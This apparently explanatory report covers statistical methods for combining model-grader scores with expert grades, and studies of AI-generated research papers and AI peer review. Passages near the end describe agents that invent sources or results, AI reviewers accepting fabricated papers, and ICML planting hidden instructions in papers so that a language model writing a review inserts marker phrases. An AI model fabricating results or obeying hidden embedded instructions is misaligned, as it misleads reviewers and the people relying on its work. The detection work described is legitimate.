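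Real graders fall somewhere in between. Dorner and colleagues took the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024 and graded them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from school to professional level. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key, 79% of which were correct, the ranking changed a great deal. When they simulated a key that was only 60% correct but had its mistakes at random, the ranking hardly changed, because random mistakes affect all the models alike. A ranking therefore depends more on whether a grader's mistakes vary with the model than on how many mistakes it makes.

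### Correcting cheap scores with expert grades

*Prediction-powered inference* measures the grader's bias separately for each model and removes it. The model grader scores a large number of outputs, and experts grade a small random sample as well. Let *s* be the expert grade and *g* the model grader's score, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If *n* outputs have both scores and another *N* have only the cheap one, then:

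**estimate = mean of g over the N outputs + mean of (s − g) over the n outputs**

Suppose an automated grader accepts 61% of 10,000 outputs. On a further 200 outputs, the grader accepts 63% and experts accept 59%. The grader's pass rate on this sample is four points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 57%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the procedure it would average out to the true pass rate, however poor the grader. With enough expert grades, the method will therefore rank models correctly.

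With few expert grades, though, the correction is itself noisy, and a poor grader can make the estimate worse than the experts' average alone. A tuning weight λ prevents this:

**estimate = mean of s over the n outputs + λ × (mean of g over the N outputs − mean of g over the n outputs)**

At λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the first formula again. The best value is:

**λ = Cov(s, g) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(g))**

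Var (variance) measures how much a score varies from output to output, and Cov (covariance) measures how far two scores vary together. Here the best weight is about 0.6. The experts' sample happened to contain outputs that the grader scores two points higher than usual, so the tuned estimate lowers the experts' 59% by 1.2 points to 57.8%.

The same quantities determine how many expert grades the method saves. If *N* is very large, the grader's overall average is practically exact, and the only remaining noise comes from the *n* outputs with both scores. The variance of the estimate is then:

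**(Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, g) + λ² Var(g)) / n**

At the best weight this equals Var(s) × (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the correlation between expert grades and cheap scores. Experts alone would give Var(s) / n. The *sample efficiency factor*, which is how many times more expert grades one would need to reach the same precision without the cheap scores, is therefore:

**1 / (1 − ρ²)**

For model A, Var(s) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and Var(g) is 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.238. The experts and the grader accept the same 51% of outputs, so the covariance is 0.51 − 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.144. That makes ρ² about 0.36 and the factor about 1.57, so 200 expert grades combined with the grader's scores give the same precision as about 314 expert grades alone. The standard error of the pass rate falls from 3.5 to 2.8 percentage points. With λ fixed at 1, the precision would match that of only 253 expert grades.

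A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a grader saves expert work, because much of the agreement can be chance. If a model passes 90% of its tasks and a grader accepts 90% of outputs at random, the grader agrees with experts 82% of the time, but ρ is zero and the grader saves no expert work. Dorner and colleagues suggest *balanced agreement*, the average of the share of good outputs the grader accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects. It is 50% for the random grader and 80% for the one that scored model A.

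The factor also assumes a large supply of outputs for the grader to score. With a limited supply, ρ² in the formula has to be divided by 1 + n/N. On a benchmark with 220 tasks, like GDPval, and one output per task, suppose experts graded 110 outputs and the grader scored all 220. At model A's correlation, this would give about as much precision as 134 expert grades alone. Matching the precision of 220 expert grades would require more tasks, which experts usually have to write too. Collecting several outputs per task would help less than adding tasks, because outputs for the same task share its difficulty.

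### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor cannot exceed two under these conditions:

- Expert grades and cheap scores are both pass or fail.
- Experts grade a random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate is unbiased.
- The grader agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes (0.5 ≤ agreement rate ≤ pass rate).

The limit holds for any such estimate and any number of scores from the grader. The last condition is usually summarized as the grader being no more accurate than the model it grades. That is literally true for yes/no questions, where the agreement rate equals the grader's accuracy. For other work, the condition compares how well the grader judges with how well the model performs. A grader that accepted everything would agree with experts as often as the model passes, so the limit applies to any grader whose raw agreement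 is no higher than this. By symmetry, it also applies to models that mostly fail. If a model passes 25% of its tasks, the limit holds for any grader with 50% to 75% agreement.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good and the grader makes ten mistakes. The mistakes do the least damage if they are all false alarms, so the grader rejects the ten bad outputs and ten good ones. Experts would then find all 80 accepted outputs good, along with half of the 20 rejected ones. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the experts' grades as a whole, so the factor is 1.8. With 99 good outputs and one mistake, it is 1.98. As the model and grader approach perfection, the factor approaches two but never exceeds it.

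Three numbers describe how *s* and *g* behave together: the pass rate, the share of good outputs the grader accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects. The first part of the full proof shows that prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the minimum variance for unbiased estimates, so no other unbiased method can do better with the same scores. The second part finds the combination of the three numbers that makes ρ² as large as the conditions allow. The maximum lies at one of two extremes. If the grader rejects every bad output, as in the example, ρ² can approach one half. If it accepts every bad output, which happens when it shares all of the model's mistakes, as in the yes/no test with the reversed ranking, ρ² is at most one ninth and the factor at most 1.125.

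Model A's grader doesn't meet the conditions, because its 81% agreement is higher than the 60% pass rate. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit that covers this case. If the model passes at least half its tasks, and the ratio of the grader's mistakes to the model's failures, ε, is at most 1, the factor can't exceed 2/ε. With 19 mistakes and 40 failures per hundred outputs, the limit is 4.2. The actual factor was 1.57, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee larger savings.

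In experiments, the savings factor was mostly below two, even where the theorem allowed more. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chat answers, it sometimes came close to two with GPT-4 as the grader but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was below two even when the strongest model graded the weakest. Earlier studies also found that prediction-powered inference rarely made a set of expert grades worth more than 1.5 times as many, and never twice as many.

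A grader can report a probability instead of a verdict, so the evaluator can see which cases are doubtful. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities on MMLU raised the factor, bringing it slightly above two for a model five points less accurate than Llama. For Claude 3.5, which is stronger than Llama, the factor stayed below two, as a version of the theorem for probabilities predicts.

These graders are old, but the theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the model. If a new grader agrees with experts 90% of the time, the theorem doesn't apply to a model that passes 60% of its tasks, but it does apply to one that passes 92%. If OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval still agrees with experts only about 66% of the time, the theorem probably applies when it grades the leading models, which now win or tie about 85% of comparisons.

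The solution is to make judging easier than doing the work. With a reference answer, a grader may only have to check whether two answers match. If it accepted 98% of good outputs and rejected 98% of bad ones from a model with a 60% pass rate, the expert grades would stretch about 12 times as far. Tools can also make judging easier, for example by letting the grader run code or look up a citation that the model invented. A rubric gives the grader knowledge it lacks, but only on the points the rubric covers. With rubrics like those in *Into the Unknown*, the same grader could save experts a lot of work in judging whether a paper met its goal, but little in judging its scientific quality.

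### Choosing which outputs experts grade

The theorem assumes that experts grade randomly chosen outputs, but an evaluator who already has low-cost scores can use them to choose which outputs experts grade. In the example with 90 good outputs out of 100, every accepted output was good. An evaluator who knew that could have experts grade only the rejected outputs, which would raise the factor from 1.8 to 9. However, only expert grades could establish that the accepted outputs are all good.

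A safer design is *stratified sampling*. The evaluator groups outputs with similar automatic scores, has experts grade the same share of each group, and weights the groups by size. The final figure contains only expert grades, and the automatic scores just keep the sample from having too many easy or hard cases by chance. For an automatic grader that gives only pass or fail, this saves exactly as much expert grading as prediction-powered inference with the best weight and a large supply of outputs. For model A, the saving is again a factor of 1.57.

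*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated methods improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues took datasets in which people had already judged every output, hid those judgements, and revealed only the ones each method selected. Three datasets recorded which of two answers people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, recorded whether the sources cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. Most tests used judgements of a quarter of the outputs and ten groups of similar scores. Accuracy was measured by *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between an estimate and the result from all the human judgements.

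On the preference data, sampling without these groups made the mean squared error 7% to 62% larger, and for some systems in AttributedQA the error more than doubled. Using the scores to apply a linear correction to the stratified estimate reduced the error by only another 1% to 5.3%, even with the best possible fixed weights, which nobody could know in advance. Without the groups, corrections had reduced it by up to 38% on the preference data. Grouping and correction mostly use the same information, so once outputs with similar scores are grouped, differences in score can explain little more.

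#### Sending more grades to uncertain cases

Experts' time is most useful where their verdicts vary. A group of outputs that is half good and half bad needs many grades, but a couple are enough if experts would reject every output in the group. Since the variation is unknown beforehand, Liu and colleagues estimated it from the grader's confidence. The error fell for 13 of the 19 systems in AttributedQA, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one system.

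The grader rated the answers in that system's highest-scoring group as almost certain to be well supported, so the method reduced the group's share from 25 human judgements to five. People had found only 77% of those answers well supported, so the method cut human grading where the grader was overconfident. When Liu and colleagues made the graders' confidence more extreme, the error increased in 26 of 27 tests. Making it more moderate reduced the error in 20.

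An *adaptive* design spends part of the budget on a pilot to find out where verdicts vary. In these tests, the pilot used at least a fifth of the human judgements. Allocating the budget based on the pilot alone gave larger errors than allocating it based on the proxy scores for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations beat the proxy scores alone for 17 systems, with a typical error reduction of 7%. On the preference data, it helped in only one of eight tests.

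A small pilot can also bias the estimate and make it look too precise. If the pilot happens to find no variation in a group, that group gets few further grades, and the chance result keeps a large weight in the average. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The usual intervals did so only 75% to 91% of the time with shares based on the pilot alone, and 88% to 94% with the averaged shares.

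Other methods choose individual outputs instead of groups. One of them, RobustASI, beat random selection for 18 of the 19 systems when the rest of the procedure stayed the same, but it beat simple stratified sampling for only four. It also exceeded its planned number of human judgements in about 48% of runs. Liu and colleagues recommend starting by sampling equally from each group and adding complications only if they improve on that.

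#### How many grades to buy

Kim addresses the question that comes before all of these choices. In a *two-stage design*, the model grader first scores all *N* outputs, and experts then grade *n* of them. If a study would need *n*\* expert grades without the model grader, the variance formula gives:

**n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N/n\* − ρ²)**

Here *N* includes the outputs that experts grade. In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 expert grades (*n*\*), and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 model grades, 65 expert grades are enough. However many outputs the model scores, the study still needs at least *n*\* × (1 − ρ²) expert grades, which is 60 in this example. At model A's correlation, the minimum is 127.

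The saving depends on estimating ρ² accurately before the study. If ρ² turned out to be 0.36 instead of 0.70, the 65 expert grades would be equivalent to about 100, half the number the study needed. A pilot estimate of 0.70 from 50 outputs is roughly compatible with any true value between 0.5 and 0.8, so a cautious evaluator should plan with a figure near the bottom of that range.

If the model predicts expert grades well on some kinds of question and badly on others, experts should grade more of the latter. Kim calculates that this saves up to 12.9% of expert grades when ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing the expert grades badly between the two kinds wastes many more. In one example with 500 outputs of each kind, the best design needs 94 expert grades, while an equally precise design needs 195, mostly because it uses 150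 on outputs the model already grades well.

### Correcting by known error rates

Another method comes from medicine, where doctors estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. Let *p* be the pass rate the grader reports, *q*₁ the share of good outputs it accepts and *q*₀ the share of bad ones it rejects. The corrected pass rate is:

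**(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

For model A this is (0.61 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1), which recovers the true 60%. The same grader would give a pass rate of 43% for a model whose true rate is 30%, and 79% for one whose true rate is 90%, so it makes weak models look better and strong ones worse.

Unlike prediction-powered inference, this correction can stay accurate when the pass rate changes. Suppose an evaluator has expert grades only for an older model that passes 30% of its tasks, and the grader overstated that pass rate by 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from model A's 61% gives 48%, which is far too low. The error-rate formula still gives 60%, because it uses the grader's error rates on good and bad outputs, not how many of each the older model produced. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

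An evaluator can reuse old expert grades for a new model only if the grader still accepts the same share of good work and rejects the same share of bad work, as the formula assumes. If the new model makes subtler mistakes and the grader rejects only 55% of its bad outputs instead of 75%, the reported pass rate becomes 69% and the "corrected" one 73%. This is a likely way for the correction to fail on a much stronger model, and only new expert grades can detect it.

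The method also wastes information when experts have graded the new model. Dividing by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here, magnifies the random error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method in large samples, even with λ fixed at 1. The table shows what 200 expert grades for model A are worth if the grader has also scored a very large number of outputs.

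| Method | Equivalent number of expert grades |
|---|---|
| Correction by error rates | 114 |
| Experts alone | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 253 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 314 |
| Stratified sampling by pass and fail | 314 |

In this case the evaluator would do better to ignore the model grader than to correct its scores using its error rates. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time before this correction can beat using expert grades alone. None of the seven model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

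On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models a few points apart. Lee and colleagues narrow the intervals by collecting more grades for whichever kind of output, good or bad, contributes more to the uncertainty. This is easiest with a store of graded outputs, because nobody knows which outputs are good until an expert has read them.

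### Which grader saves the most when models are compared

Evaluators often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt prediction-powered inference to that question. They have two systems do the same tasks and compare the difference between their human scores with the difference between their automatic scores. The *prediction-powered saving ratio* is the squared correlation between those two differences, averaged over all pairs of systems:

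**saving ratio = average over pairs of corr(Y₁ − Y₂, F₁ − F₂)²**

*Y* stands for the human scores and *F* for the automatic ones. A ratio of 0.4 means that an evaluator with plenty of automatic scores can reach the same precision with about 40% fewer human judgements. An efficiency factor of two means 50% fewer, and model A's factor of 1.57 means 36% fewer.

When two systems are compared, a grader may have a much lower saving ratio than its correlation with experts on a single model would suggest. Some tasks are hard for every system, and a grader can match experts fairly well just by giving those tasks low scores. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes this shared difficulty, so the saving ratio then depends on whether the grader can tell which of two attempts at the same task is better.

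Gao and colleagues tested their methods on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Comparing two systems on the same texts was generally more efficient than comparing them on different ones. The saving ratio separated good automatic metrics from bad ones more clearly than the usual measures of agreement did, and resampling showed that it closely tracked the actual savings. The ratio uses the squared correlation, so even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can get a high ratio. Such a metric would be useless alone, but a few human judgements reveal that its sign is reversed, and the correction then uses this. An average over all pairs of systems can still hide a low ratio for the two best, which may be the pair that matters.

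More accurate individual scores don't always produce a better ranking. When Liu and colleagues sent more of the human judgements to cases where the grader was unsure, they got more accurate scores for most of the 19 systems in AttributedQA. But with 100 judgements per system, this method picked the wrong winner in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for equal shares. A ranking depends on the differences between systems, so one badly estimated system near the top can make the ranking wrong.

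Most of these methods become unreliable when there are very few expert grades. The best λ has to be estimated from the same grades, which adds noise. In the tests on preference data, fitting a separate weight for each of ten groups made the error 3% to 9% larger than it was with no correction. Too many groups can also leave too few grades in each. With 100 human judgements and 40 groups, 30 of the groups got only two judgements, and halving the number of groups gave better results.

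The usual confidence intervals also assume that errors follow a bell curve, which may not hold for a few dozen pass-or-fail grades. Gao and colleagues offer a *permutation test*, which shuffles the signs of the observed differences to see how easily chance could have produced the result. This test doesn't require a bell curve, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average. A system that is usually slightly better but occasionally fails badly would violate that assumption.

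Rare failures are difficult for all of these methods. If 3% of a model's outputs contain a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 200 expert-graded outputs will include about six of them. An evaluator can estimate the overall pass rate quite well from that sample, but can't reliably judge from six cases whether the model grader catches such mistakes.

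## Expert review of AI-generated research ideas and papers

Statistical methods reduce the number of outputs that experts have to grade, but grading even a sample of research is slow. The time per review depends on what the expert is given. In two studies at Stanford University, reviewers needed 32 minutes for a written research idea and 52.5 minutes for a finished project with its code and a short paper. A conference reviewer may spend a few hours on a full-length paper, and a specialist may need days to find out whether its conclusions hold. Reviewing only the ideas would save time, but the Stanford studies suggest that verdicts on ideas are a poor guide to how the research turns out.

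### Ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compares natural language processing research ideas from people and from an AI agent. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. The 49 human writers received $300 each and spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals. The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics and then ranked them. Only about 200 per topic were distinct. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and in a small test experts could no longer tell which ones came from the AI.

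Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews at $25 each, which took about 157 hours in total. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, didn't differ reliably. The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot. On average, they placed the submitted idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

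The reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, took the ideas that one half ranked in the top or bottom quarter, and checked whether the other half also rated them as good or bad. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on all the ideas would probably be lower, because the measure leaves out the middling ones. The same measure gave 66.0% for papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for language-model papers at ICLR, another such conference, in 2024. Reviewers of finished papers can look at the results, which reviewers of ideas don't have.

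AI judges did worse, with the best of the five that Si and colleagues tested matching the reviewers' verdicts 53.3% of the time and the worst 43.3%. The best one, which compared proposals in pairs, had earlier been tested on pairs of ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals, and picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. That success didn't carry over to new ideas, possibly because a proposal based on a finished paper can contain hints that the method worked, and because the model may have seen some of the papers in training. Si and colleagues add that even an AI judge that matched human agreement could be relying on superficial features.

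### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

The reviewers' overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel they found an idea, but had almost no correlation with its feasibility (0.10). Si, Hashimoto and Yang then paid researchers to carry out the ideas to see how they would work in practice (*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 2025). Of the 66 people who signed up, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. The organisers randomly assigned each person an idea from their preferred topics, without revealing whether it came from a human or an AI. The researchers had three months and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method.

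The experts who carried out the 43 ideas spent an average of 103 hours each, or about 4,400 hours in total. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus each, this cost roughly $114,000, not counting computing. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the code and papers, at $50 per review. The table compares the ideas' scores before and after they were carried out.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
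|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. But with only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse.

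Luck in the first round probably explains part of the fall. The AI ideas in this group first scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the full study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas first scored slightly below the average for human ideas in the full study. Since the reviewers agreed so little, a second reading would probably have narrowed the gap even if nobody had done the experiments. But that effect is too small to account for a fall of almost two points.

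A better explanation is that reviewers tend to assume a proposal will work. One wrote about an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method hardly improved on a simple prompt, or that the experiments lacked an obvious comparison. Across the 43 ideas, scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases.

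Some AI proposals also called for human evaluation that nobody would pay for. Reviewers liked one proposal's plan to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a model grader instead, and a reviewer then complained that without human evaluation it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, and from no human ideas. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

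Quick review can still show that an idea isn't new, since that doesn't require an experiment. In 80 of the 298 proposal reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers as evidence of this. But anyone who had chosen between the human and AI proposals by score would have favoured the AI ones and gained nothing. Carrying out an idea and reviewing the result took about 106 hours of skilled work, nearly 90 times as much as reviewing the proposal.

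Most of those hours went into the experiments, which AI agents may be able to take over. The only human work left would then be about four reviews of each finished project, which take less than four hours in total. Both studies covered only prompting research and used a 2024 model. Newer models may have better ideas and may also be better at predicting which ideas will work.

### Research questions graded by the people who had answered them

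Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results, a method they call *shadow evaluation*. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

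One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data of a different kind from its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented graphics processors. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

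The graders rejected both papers. On NeurIPS's scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, and the graders were confident in their scores. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. The literature reviews impressed both graders, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas.

The agents had then dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, found its methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their model budget.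 The papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

During the project, the agents could consult an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its praise too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that two bad papers aren't enough to tell whether an AI reviewer recognises quality or just rejects everything. The human check of the AI judge in *Into the Unknown* has the same limitation.

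The evidence comes from only two questions and five runs. Two of the runs were pilots, and one repeated a question with GPT-5.6 Sol and showed most of the same faults. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement of AI is imminent. A less involved reviewer might have given slightly higher scores, but probably not high enough for an acceptance, because the faults were so basic. Stronger models have appeared since, but none of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, some by GPT-6 Astra, met the scientists' conditions either.

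Grading in this depth takes days per paper, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two. The questions also can't be reused once the original paper is public, as the persona paper now is, because a new agent can find the answer online. To get 50 such verdicts on every new model, an evaluator would have to keep finding research groups with a finished, unpublished paper and several days to spare.

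### What acceptance by peer review proves

Developers can get expert reviews more easily by submitting AI-written papers to a conference, where volunteers review them. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, submitted three papers written by a system from the company Sakana AI to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

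One paper, which reported that a technique for training neural networks had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. These were high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew the paper, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not score high enough to be accepted. Workshops typically accept 60 to 80% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at the main conferences, and Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers would have met a main conference's standard.

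People also did some of the selecting. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and the researchers picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best paper. When they later inspected the code behind the successful paper, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the paper's results unreliable. The reviewers had asked for a clearer rationale and a wider range of experiments, but Yamada and colleagues don't report any reviewer criticism of the overlap.

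Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

Such an acceptance shows that a system can produce a paper that reviewers consider good enough, but not how often it does. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can report the successes without disclosing the failures.

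Peer review is also unreliable for papers written by people. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

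Reviewers even miss faults that anyone could check. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained fabricated citations. Checking whether a cited paper exists takes a minute or two, so reviewers probably took these citations on trust. Agents that invent sources or results can benefit from this trust, so acceptance is weaker evidence of soundness for an AI-written paper than for one whose authors have a reputation to lose.

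### AI reviewers

AI reviewers might be able to do this checking instead. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, at AAAI-26, a general AI conference that reviewed its papers in late 2025. The organisers gave every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. The system wrote 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 each. At an hour per review, people would have needed about 23,000 hours.

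Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 survey forms about individual reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% thought the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasts and opponents of AI reviewing may both have had too much influence.

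The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites similar earlier findings that AI reviews concentrated on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts did. AI reviews are therefore a better substitute for experts in checking a paper's methods than in deciding whether the research was worth doing.

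Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one deliberate fault. It found 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. The rate was 76% for errors of correctness but 45% for faults in how a paper presented its significance. These figures don't count false alarms. No human reviewers took the test, and the results can't be compared directly with those of the experiment in which one review out of 79 caught the flaw.

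Deliberate deception is harder to detect. *BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers, sometimes after flagging problems with their integrity, and that attempts to detect the fabrication did barely better than guessing. The models it tested are now old, but even a stronger reviewer would lack some of the evidence, because an empirical paper, unlike a mathematical proof, doesn't contain all the evidence for its claims. Well-invented numbers also look like real ones. Giving the reviewer access to the code and logs, as *Into the Unknown* did with its AI judge, probably helps more than asking it to be careful.

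#### Trials with human reviewers

Other trials have used AI to support human reviewers. In a study of over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviews before authors saw them. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their reviews.

At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two reviewing policies: a strict one that prohibited language models, and a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers moved 1,686 at random to the strict policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. ICML accepted 27.0% of papers under the strict policy and 26.5% under the permissive one. Average scores were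 nearly identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, though reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

The trial suggests that allowing limited AI assistance doesn't change decisions much. It can't show what would happen if AI did the judging, or whether either group of reviews was accurate. The strength of the test also depends on how many reviewers followed the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict policy admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive one. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, found a smaller difference, classifying 59% of sampled reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the strict policy and 37% for the rest. If the detector is closer to the truth, the trial would have measured less than a quarter of any effect AI use had on scores.

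ICML also hid instructions in the papers it sent out under the strict policy, so that a language model would insert two unusual phrases into any review it wrote. This caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that at ICLR 2026, which permitted AI assistance, Pangram flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated.

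Evaluators often use conference reviews as a human standard, but the reviews are less suitable for this when models write some of them. If a fifth of the reviews come from models, a model grader that agrees with them may partly be agreeing with other models. A study that needs grades from human experts has to recruit and pay its own reviewers, as the Stanford studies did.

### Reviewer capacity

Conferences turn to AI reviewers partly because submissions have grown so fast.

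| Conference | Earlier submissions | Submissions for 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 | 277% |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | 3,182 (2023) | 6,730 | 112% |
| AAAI | about 15,000 (2025) | over 30,000 | about 100% |

About 17,300 people wrote 90,822 reviews for ICML's main track in 2026, or roughly five each. Even at the 52.5 minutes that the Stanford reviewers needed for a four-page paper, these reviews would take almost 80,000 hours. At three hours each, they would take about 270,000. The load at ICLR 2026 was slightly lighter, with 18,054 reviewers writing 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

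Nobody has measured how much of the growth is due to AI. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cautions that the ICLR counts don't show that automation caused more submissions or that any reviewer's load increased. Testing those claims would require data on the papers themselves and on reviewers' assignments and hours. Comparing ICML with CHI gives a rough hint. Researchers in both fields had access to the same AI writing tools, yet submissions grew more than twice as fast at ICML, so much of the growth there probably reflects the popularity of AI research. But machine-learning researchers may also have automated more of their work, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

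Submissions to AAAI doubled, but its committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people, so there were fewer papers per member than the year before. Biswas and colleagues warn, however, that recruiting so widely brings in less experienced reviewers. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) reports that the chairs at CHI described a "diluted review process" and a "collapse in reviewer recruitment".

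ICML requires qualified authors to serve as reviewers, so its supply of reviewers grows with the number of people who submit. This works less well if AI increases the number of papers per author. If every author submitted twice as many papers, each reviewer would have to write twice as many reviews, or each paper would get half as many. ICML had 76,159 authors and fewer than 18,000 reviewers in 2026, so it could require more authors to review, but many of those who don't already may not be experienced enough to judge research.

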